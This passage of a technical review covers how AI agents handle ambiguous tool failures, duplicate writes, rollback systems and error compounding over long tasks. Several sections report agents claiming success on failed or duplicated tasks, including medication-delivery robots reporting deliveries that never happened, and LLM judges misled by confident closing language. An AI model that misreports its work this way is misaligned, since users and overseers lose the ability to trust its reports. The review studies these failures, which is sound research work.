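More elaborate advice had a smaller effect. Five sentences about timeouts, delayed reads and keys raised exactly-once success from 59% to 67% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and from 74% to 77% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but had no effect on the other two models. The content of the tool descriptions mattered more. When Li deleted the statements about how soon a read shows new entries, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched trials. Adding a warning that the write is not idempotent didn't reduce duplicates.

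Agents also showed no sign of being more careful with actions that can't be undone. After an ambiguous error, they repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking in 9.6% of trials, and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but a designer shouldn't rely on a model to handle irreversible actions more carefully.

### When checking made things worse

One social platform in the sandbox offers no way to list past posts. Frontier models duplicated fewer writes there than where they could check a list, contrary to what a designer would expect. They duplicated 13% of writes when the request had taken effect despite an error. The rate was 28% for non-idempotent writes with an up-to-date list and 31% for those with a delayed one. Agents that could not check asked the operator in 87% of trials. Agents that could check did so, and relied on a list that could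 not show requests still being processed.

This result depends heavily on the operator, who looks up what happened, always tells the truth and answers within 15 simulated minutes. A real user may take two days or may know no more than the agent. The 13% also comes from a single tool in one type of task, so something else about that task could have contributed. A service should still show its payment list, but an empty list should come with a statement of what it can't show, so that the agent has a reason to ask someone.

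A larger comparison, between up-to-date and delayed lists, supports the same conclusion. In 947 trials where the reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating the write, the duplicate rate was 0.8% with up-to-date lists and 13.4% with delayed ones.

The model is told that the guard will verify before any identical retry. With this assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator after 3% of late commits instead of 12%, and checked and retried after 88% instead of 59%. Again surprisingly, its duplicate rate for late commits rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard can't detect requests in flight either.

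Li blames the promise and suggests that a harness attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is unknown without claiming to resolve it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. When Li tested the guard without its messages to the model, the duplicate rate stayed at 36%, but the test covered only the two models that the guard helps most, so it doesn't explain GPT-6 Sol's behaviour. The guard was clearly worth having for the weakest of the four models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, where it raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76%.

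### Reports that hide the duplicate

Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials that contained a duplicate, usually without listing anything as uncertain. Li's figures imply that nearly half of the duplicates came from redelivery, where the agent saw only a success and had no reason to doubt it. But an agent that has checked a list and repeated the write after a timeout does have reason for doubt, and should report the write as uncertain. Better reporting by the model would help with timeouts, but to find redelivered payments, somebody has to compare the payment list with what the agent intended.

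Agents also make false reports when there has been no ambiguous error. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the airline and retail customer-service tasks they failed, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the customer can also act on the system. In *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant*, a study of robots that deliver medication, each model had ten trials. One model never reported a delivery that hadn't happened, GPT-5.4 mini did so once, and a smaller model did so four times. In those cases the model skipped steps and wrote a closing message, though no tool had reported a failure.

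*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether other language models could review an agent's work, using five judge models and five ways of prompting them. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because confident closing language swayed the judges whatever the tool records showed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. For the payments errand, the harness needs neither a judge nor a classifier, because it can write the final report from its own intent records, marking each coworker as paid, unpaid or unknown, and leave the model to phrase the covering note.

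### How the label on a key changes the decision

LIMBO's agents could take up to 40 steps, whereas RetryBench (Liu and colleagues) tests a single decision. The model is told that a request has timed out and that a lookup finds nothing, though the lookup may be out of date. The prompt also gives the original idempotency key and explains that the service will honour it. The right choice is to retry with that key.

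The researchers then added one line showing a second key that offers no protection, and varied only its description. Each description appeared in 40 decisions across four software tasks, such as creating an issue. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Description of the second key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
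| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The pattern held with three new phrasings of each kind. Luna chose the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrase contained "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when the phrase was neutral, such as "another key string".

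In the last row of the table, the warning prevented any use of the wrong key, but it also kept Luna from making a safe retry in 18 decisions. A test that counted only duplicates would give "alternative" and "unrelated" the same score. Counting only good endings would miss some uses of the wrong key, because a retry with the wrong key does no harm if the first request happened to fail.

Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the right key in all 40 decisions for every description. The weakness may therefore be limited to Luna, which was tested with its reasoning turned off, using phrasings the researchers chose. But stray keys can easily reach a model through a log or a retrieved example, and the model doesn't have to choose a key if the harness fills it in.

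In a second experiment of 768 decisions, Liu and colleagues offered no key and varied the order of the options in the prompt. Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks. The researchers don't say which behaviour was better, because the prompt didn't explain how unreliable the lookup was, but it is worrying that list order can affect whether an agent repeats a write.

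Results from a single decision don't carry over to a whole task. In one of the supporting tests, GPT-5.6 Sol treated the outcome as unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where the model could keep acting, Li found that it created duplicates in 65% of trials with a late commit.

### Smaller trials and the choice of baseline

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), also a preprint, introduced the method of giving an agent the same timeout in two cases, one where the write had happened and one where it hadn't. As Li describes it, Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates and found that without a status query or a stable key, they retried blindly about half the time. The frontier models in LIMBO did much better and usually checked first. Differences in models, tasks or tools could explain the gap. Sun's tests left out delayed reads and partly finished batches.

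IdempotencyBench (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) uses a hidden effect ledger, as LIMBO does, to show which retry systems allow duplicates. Gopnal Swamy found that idempotency keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. Because the agents were scripted, the results don't show how often a language model would change a key.

Mansoor and colleagues tested their verify-before-retry wrapper in 300 runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. They ran each combination of two tasks and three fault levels 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it.

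| Task | Fault level | Duplicates without the wrapper | Duplicates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send one welcome message | Low | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 76% | 20% |

These large reductions are relative to agents that were instructed to retry a failed call without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison shows that checking works better than blind retrying, but not how much the wrapper adds to an agent that is free to check for itself. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore treats blind retry only as a lower reference point and calls for a comparison with an agent that combines checking, waiting and idempotency keys.

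The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their table gives p-values of 0.050 and 0.062 for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, just outside the usual threshold of 0.05. Duplicates in 20% of runs would be unlikely if the keys worked, so the simulated tools may not have enforced the keys on every write.

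In a separate run on the customer task, the researchers compared the full wrapper with a version that checks but never retries. The version without retries did slightly better, with 80% task success against 72% and duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%. They conclude that checking accounts for most of the gain and that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

Li made the missing comparison by testing a wrapper modelled on theirs with agents that could decide whether to check. The wrapper changed the exactly-once success rate by one percentage point or less for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and raised it from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

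## Recovering a task that is half done

Suppose the agent has paid five coworkers, Alex's payment has timed out, and the agent hasn't yet tried to pay the last two, Dana and Erik. No emails have gone out. If the payment service accepts idempotency keys, the harness can resend Alex's payment under the same key, pay Dana and Erik, and email everybody. Recovery is harder if the service has neither keys nor a published limit on how long a payment can stay in flight. In that case, if Alex's payment isn't listed, its outcome remains unknown however long the harness waits.

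The harness can then pay Alex again, undo the five payments, continue with the steps that don't depend on Alex, or hand the task to the user.

| Choice | If Alex's first payment takes effect | If it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward and pay Alex again | Alex has $400 and the others have $200 each | All eight have $200 |
| Undo | Five people have to send their money back; Alex keeps his | Five people have to send their money back; Alex has nothing |
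| Continue with the independent steps | All eight have $200; Alex's email waits | Seven have $200; Alex's payment and email wait |
| Hand over at once | Six have $200; Dana and Erik wait | Five have $200; Alex, Dana and Erik wait |

Undoing the five payments makes little sense here, because the user owes money to all eight people and those payments are correct whatever happened to Alex's. Undoing suits tasks where a partial result is worse than none, such as a trip with a hotel but no flight.

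Continuing with the remaining steps gets the most done without risking a duplicate, but the harness has to check that those steps are independent. Here they aren't, because the payments share a balance. If the user started with $1,500, the account now holds $500, or $300 if Alex's payment has gone through. Paying both Dana and Erik could then put $100 on the user's card. The harness should therefore treat Alex's $200 as spent until it confirms that the payment failed, which leaves enough for Dana but not for Erik.

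When the agent can send the emails depends on how the designer has divided the work. A single message telling all eight people that their money has arrived has to wait until Alex's payment is confirmed. If each person gets a separate message, the agent can send each one as soon as that person's payment is confirmed, then hand over only the question of Alex's payment.

### How a saga undoes a task

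The usual method for undoing a task in steps is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) summarises it, a saga breaks a large transaction into smaller ones, each complete in itself and each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensations are C₁ to Cₙ, a saga that has to give up after step *k* runs

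T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If one reservation fails, the software cancels the others, although the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

The sequence works only if the software knows which step it reached. If the software doesn't know whether Alex's payment went through, claiming a refund could be as wrong as paying him again, so a saga has to settle this before it starts to undo anything. A service could make this easier by letting callers cancel a payment by its key, as long as it also refuses any later request with that key.

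Somebody also has to decide how to compensate for each step. *SagaLLM* (2025), Chang and Geng's system for multi-agent plans, saves each step's inputs and outputs to work out what to reverse, and orders the compensations using a dependency graph. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for prompting a language model to find the compensation for each tool, since the model may invent one. For payments, the designer can avoid this problem by writing the compensation into the inventory of actions beforehand.

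### What compensation cannot repair

A compensation is a new action that doesn't erase the original one. If the agent pays Alex twice and gets $200 back, another payment may already have failed or gone to the card before the refund. An email is harder to compensate for, because deleting the sender's copy doesn't remove the message from Alex's inbox, and the agent can only send another email.

The compensation can also time out. Suppose Alex was paid $200 twice, and the harness asks the payment app to refund one of the payments. The request times out, so the harness asks again. If both requests take effect, Alex has nothing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, therefore treats a timeout during compensation as a new unknown outcome and allows a repeat only if the service filters duplicate compensations too.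 In the payments errand, a refund needs its own row, key and intent record, just like a payment.

Running compensations in reverse order isn't always enough. Zhu and colleagues also forbid compensating a step while another step that depends on it is in place or might still take effect. If the harness tried to send an email saying "your money has arrived" and can't confirm whether it went out, reclaiming the money could make that email false.

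### Preparing everything first and releasing it last

In many tasks, the agent has less to undo if it does the harmless work first. It can draft the emails, build the payment list, check the balance and ask the user to confirm before any money moves. If it finds a mistake, the harness throws the drafts away.

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, applies this idea to all of an agent's tool calls. It sorts their effects into three main classes:

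- Reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, take place at once. If the task fails, Atomix compensates for them.
- Bufferable effects, such as changes to local files, wait in a buffer, and Atomix applies or discards them at the end.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait until the whole group of actions commits.

When the agent calls a tool in the last class, it gets a reply that the action is queued. The agent therefore can't use the real result, such as a payment's confirmation number, in a later step of the same group.

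Before it releases anything, Atomix checks that no earlier conflicting work is unfinished. Each group of actions *T* has an order number *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a frontier, a marker that rises as earlier work on that resource finishes. The group may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* reads or may change.

If one of the user's agents is already paying the rent, other agents' payments from the same account wait until that payment finishes. The software that coordinates the agents has to determine correctly when the next payment can start. If the rent payment times out, the software can't be sure it has finished unless the payment service publishes a maximum time that a request can remain in progress.

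Mohammadi and colleagues tested the rule for irreversible effects with a workflow that ended in an email. In 500 trials, the workflow had to abort for reasons such as a tool failure or a timeout, so the email shouldn't have gone out. Atomix sent none. Their version of a saga sent 400 because it could only react after sending, and restarting from a saved checkpoint sent 200 because the repeated calls sent the email again. All the methods delivered the email in another 500 trials where it should have gone out.

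Two older methods also sent no unwanted emails, but each needed more code for every tool. Atomix's result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately put the email in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

### Why eight payments cannot commit together

All eight payments in the payments errand are irreversible, so Atomix holds them until the end and then has to release them one after another. If the sixth fails permanently after five have gone through, the task is half done again. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and conclude that no software above the services can prevent it. Atomix limits its retries, stops, and records which actions took effect and which failed.

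Holding the payments back still prevents some half-finished tasks. If the agent discovers while preparing the sixth payment that it has the wrong list of people, nobody has received any money yet. Holding them back doesn't help when the fault occurs during release, as with Alex's timeout.

The eight payments can succeed or fail together only if the payment service supports a protocol for this, such as Try-Confirm-Cancel. In that protocol, the caller first reserves every item, then confirms them all or cancels them all. The harness would place eight holds of $200 and confirm them only if all eight succeeded. A confirmation could still time out, but if the service keeps the hold and accepts repeated confirmations, the harness can confirm again.

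*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it on to any other services they call, and revert everything done under it on request. It also proposes low-overhead private copies of a service's data, where an agent could try out changes before merging them. These proposals leave open how long a service should keep tentative changes when an agent's task may run for hours.

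### Restoring files and the agent's memory

Other systems concentrate on what the agent has changed on its own computer, where undoing is much easier. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent edit a temporary version of its files and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. If the finished work passes a check, the system saves the files and carries out the actions in the outbox. If not, it discards both.

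After a crash, Cordon automatically aborts work that it had prepared but not started, and flags partly finished commands for manual review. It resends an outside action only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon restored the files every time, and a follow-up check confirmed that work could resume. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Restoring the files with an ordinary Git command left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the checks. A more thorough Git clean-up passed 12 of 15, failing where the agent had changed a file's permissions. These trials are good evidence about files, but they don't show what happens to a payment whose reply is lost. The paper's larger experiment concerns security policy violations.

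Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data-analysis agent that treats each round of exploring, running code and checking the result as a unit. If a round fails its check, the agent discards the changes and keeps the failed attempt out of its memory. On 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% with a Qwen model, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With GLM-5.2, the gain was smaller, from 74.2% to 77.4%.

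In a test on one group of tasks, letting failed attempts back into the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. Forgetting failures evidently helps with data analysis, where a failed attempt leaves behind nothing that matters. Forgetting them would be dangerous with payments, because an attempt that looks like a failure may have sent Alex $200.

The same danger arises when a system rewinds an agent. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets the agent return to an earlier checkpoint. It restores both the agent's context and the environment it controls, and reuses the recorded tool results up to that point instead of running the tools again. It then adds a memory of the abandoned attempts. *L3M* (2026), which also supports rewinding, states that a rewind restores files recorded in its journal but can't undo a web request that has left the machine.

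If the harness rewinds the agent to a point before it paid Alex, the restored context won't include the payment, but Alex may still have the money. A memory of abandoned attempts may warn the agent, but the intent records should be stored where a rewind can't change them. The harness can then refuse a second payment even if the agent's context has no record of the first.

*DART* (2026) examines whether a technically possible rollback still makes sense when later steps have relied on the original action. It sets four conditions for a valid rollback point: decidability, closure, separability and controllability. Zhu and colleagues point out that even a valid rollback point in the agent's own records can't establish that a remote payment request has ended.

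| System | How it recovers | What it needs | Alex's payment, once sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues | Compensates for reversible effects and holds back irreversible ones | Code for each tool that gives its class, key, resources and any compensation | An operator deals with it if Atomix can't resolve it |
| Cordon, by Chen and colleagues | Discards file changes and unsent actions | Every call passes through Cordon, and tools declare their effects | Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence |
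| *SagaLLM* | Runs compensations in dependency order | A compensation for each step, and saved inputs and outputs | A refund, if the app allows one |
| The data agent by Sun and colleagues | Discards a failed attempt and tries again | A workspace that keeps old versions | Discarding the attempt doesn't bring it back |
| *DART* | Checks whether a rollback is valid before making it | An account of which steps depend on which | A rollback doesn't show whether the request has ended |
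| *AgentRewind* | Restores the agent and its environment to a checkpoint | An environment that it controls | It stays sent |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes.

Of the systems in the table, Atomix has the most direct test of recovery from failed tool calls. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and gave each call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, while the other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Atomix did better in the earlier email test, where the checkpoint method sent messages that should have stayed in the queue.

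### Why the remedy depends on when the fault happens

An agent may fail to recover from a fault because it couldn't do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. For pair *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the normal run succeeds and *F*ᵢ be 1 if the run with the fault succeeds. Their recovery score counts only pairs in which the agent could do the task:

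conditional recovery = Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or moving a database to a new structure. Normal runs were paired with runs in which a change took effect but the reply was lost. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of 2,880 normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

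This gap is weaker evidence about the models' judgement than it seems, because the researchers imposed the recovery method. The benchmark is more useful for comparing those methods. The simplest one repeats a call up to three times after any error, and with it Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 66% of trials in a follow-up study. In Li's experiments, where agents could decide whether to check, frontier models almost never repeated a write after a lost reply.

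Sah and colleagues did this by moving the fault. They used four multi-step tasks and two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table gives the conditional recovery score for each method.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat with a key, whether or not the service uses it | 77% | 0% | 46% |
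| Keep a local journal, without access to the service's state | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before repeating | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If the fault comes before the change, repeating the call is safe and the other methods add nothing. If it comes after, the agent must find out that the change happened, or the service must recognise the repeat. In a separate run of all 12 tasks, the researchers made every service honour keys. Recovery after a lost reply rose to 97%, with no duplicates. The 21 remaining failures came from invalid model responses, most of which occurred before the agent had called any tool.

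A fault during the change is the hardest to repair. The 26% in the table comes entirely from one task, in which the agent was replacing a running cloud service. The check showed that the new version already existed, so the agent left it alone and directed traffic to it, which worked all 80 times.

Checking failed in the other three tasks for different reasons. An interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked further commands. A storage service didn't show a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again. A database had created a table that its catalogue didn't yet list. To recover from a half-finished change, the agent must be able to see the intermediate state and have a permitted way to repair it. This is another reason to prefer eight separate payments to one batch call.

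The percentages come from only a few tasks, and repeating each task many times doesn't make up for that. The method of checking before repeating was also added to the study late. In another of the benchmark's tables, it scores 100% on seven tasks where the agent couldn't check anything and stopped. Stopping was right only because the change had always taken effect. If the request had been lost, the agent would have left the work undone.

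### Choosing the next step from the evidence

The four choices at the start of this section draw on the same limited time and money. For example, waiting to learn what happened to Alex's payment may leave too little time to pay Dana and Erik before a deadline. Zhu and colleagues built a controller that compares such choices at each step.

Like the retry rule of Liu and colleagues, it considers every state that fits the evidence so far, a set called *B* here. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the controller works out what each state would have become and keeps only those that would have produced *o*:

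*B*(new) = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B* and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

Here *f* gives the next state and obs gives what the controller would observe. The controller applies the same test to every action, not only retries, and blocks any that would cause a new violation in even one remaining state. For example, it allows a payment to Dana if the balance covers it whether or not Alex's payment has gone through. It certifies a task as complete only if every remaining state meets the goal and no pending request can later change that.

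In the main experiment, two small language models running locally proposed actions, and the controller blocked the unsafe ones. Each model handled 29 simulated cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with a planner's recommendation for the next action as well. The models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 runs with the recommendation and in 9 of 58 without it. Whenever a model succeeded on a case without the recommendation, it also succeeded with it. The models also made fewer unsafe proposals with the recommendation (123 instead of 317) and fewer false claims that the task was complete (76 instead of 218).

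The planner had much more information than a real harness would. The researchers gave it a finite model of each service, which a payment app, for example, doesn't publish. The model listed the possible starting states, the times at which pending requests might take effect, and the full sequence of results that future attempts might produce. It left out only which of these alternatives was true.

If the supplied list omits a possible state, the guarantee no longer holds. The controller stops with an error when an observation matches no listed state, but it can't detect a missing state that produces the same observations as a listed one. The researchers also developed the planner on the same families of tasks they used to test it, so the result doesn't show how well the planner handles new kinds of task.

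The planner itself may not be necessary. In a separate comparison without language models, Zhu and colleagues tested it on all 37 cases against three simpler policies, two of which followed fixed rules. All four had the same information and safety check, and each completed 28 cases. The planner spent slightly less on simulated fees than the main set of rules (188 units against 192), but it took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions, while the rules took 0.14 seconds. An earlier version of the planner did worse than the rules because in one case it kept waiting and missed the deadline for a later step.

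For the payments errand, this favours putting a few fixed rules in the harness over asking a model to choose among the four options. The harness would resend under a valid key, check where that can settle the outcome, continue with any payment that is safe in every possible state, and hand over the rest.

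## How small errors grow over a long task

The recovery rules so far deal with one fault at a time, but a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
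|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The payments errand has 16 writes, so at 99% per write about one errand in seven goes wrong.

The last column comes from setting *p*ⁿ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the length, which gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

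### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. The research organisation METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, and Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time.

Let *λ* be the failure rate per minute, and divide a task of *t* minutes into *n* equal parts. The agent gets through each part with a probability of about 1 − *λt*/*n*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the parts get shorter, this approaches

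*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* = ln 2 / *λ*

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the half-life model, the length of task an agent can complete with 80% reliability should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the length it can complete with 50% reliability, whatever its half-life. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data.

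The later Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's figures on its original set of tasks were 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would have been about 93 minutes.

People don't fit the model either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which contradicts its own squaring rule and makes the gap look smaller than it is.)

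### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

The constant *s* sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the failure rate stays constant if *κ* is 1, falls if *κ* is below 1 and rises if *κ* is above 1. The fitted values of *κ* were about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people, which suggested that an agent is most likely to fail early.

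If *κ* is 0.6, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 0.15 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, which would need a *κ* of about 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord had expected such a value and was puzzled when the model's fitted *κ* was close to that of the other models.

Ord had raised a simpler explanation for a low ratio in a footnote to the first essay, which is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, and that its failure rate never changes during a task. Across all the tasks, it reaches 80% success at 38 minutes and 50% at 2 hours 36 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The failure rate seems to fall only because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly the easy ones.

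Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a suitable mix of task difficulties can produce any curve of METR's usual type with a ratio below one quarter, whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Opus 4.5's ratio is well below one quarter, so we can't tell from its curve which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. With a constant failure rate, completing a half-hour task twice is as hard as completing one similar task of an hour. If the rate falls during a task, the second half of the long task is easier than a fresh start, so only a task of more than an hour is as hard as the two runs. If the rate rises, a task of less than an hour is enough. In Zhao's model,

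Pr(two runs both succeed at length *t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

where *k* plays the role of *κ* within a single task.

None of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence shows a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates point to a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Runs from different batches point to a rising rate for three of five strong models, but when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strong models showed a clear effect.

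Zhao reports another analysis, by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would be four times shorter, so this result also suggests that the rate rises as the task goes on.

These results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. Runs of a task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must not depend on task length, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues. METR never tested one task at several lengths, so a "rising rate" may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it personally.

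Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Opus 4.5's 80% length of 27 minutes falls in this range, where a small change in the success rate can change that length a lot. Part of the surprising ratio may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

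The uncertainty is greatest at the high reliability that payments need. Ord notes that the flexible curve above puts the 99% length at one-twentieth of what METR's type of curve predicts, and the data don't favour either. Agents also tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An average over many software tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will handle these eight payments. Running the actual errand many times would be more useful.

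### Errors that the agent repairs

The formula *p*ⁿ treats every error as fatal. If an agent makes an error with probability *q* at each step, but repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success over *n* steps is

(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent that has a 1% chance of error at each step and repairs nothing completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

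Small models seem to be far from that. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two tests of tool use over many turns. Another language model found errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired only about 19% of its wrong steps. In the example above, that repair rate would raise success from 37% to 44%.

Stronger models probably do better, since the frontier models in Li's study almost always found a payment whose reply had been lost. But an agent can also fail to act on evidence of an error that it already has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged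 a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents repair their mistakes. A Claude model annotated the runs, though its judgements on when errors began could be compared with human labels for most of them. The results still give reason not to rely on a restart. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

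They also found that in 26 of 58 hand-built runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. On the payments errand, such a harness could report eight payments when the agent had stopped after five.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes on a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Among models that answered without reasoning first, most got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

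Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history.

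Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a history of mistakes with more mistakes. They also found the effect in more realistic agent tests.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because many current agents reason this way. But the researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning. An agent paying coworkers has to look back to know whom it has paid, so reasoning may protect it less.

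Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first error. Suppose the error rate is 1% until an agent makes a mistake and 5% afterwards. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, but the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. The effect matters most on tasks that can still succeed after one error, and a designer who measures only how often runs are flawless won't see it.

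*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) later tested a related weakness in Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model processed up to 400 records and wrote a running count with each one. With its history unaltered, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one count in the history by 10, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. This differs slightly from self-conditioning, because the model kept adding 1 correctly to a wrong number.

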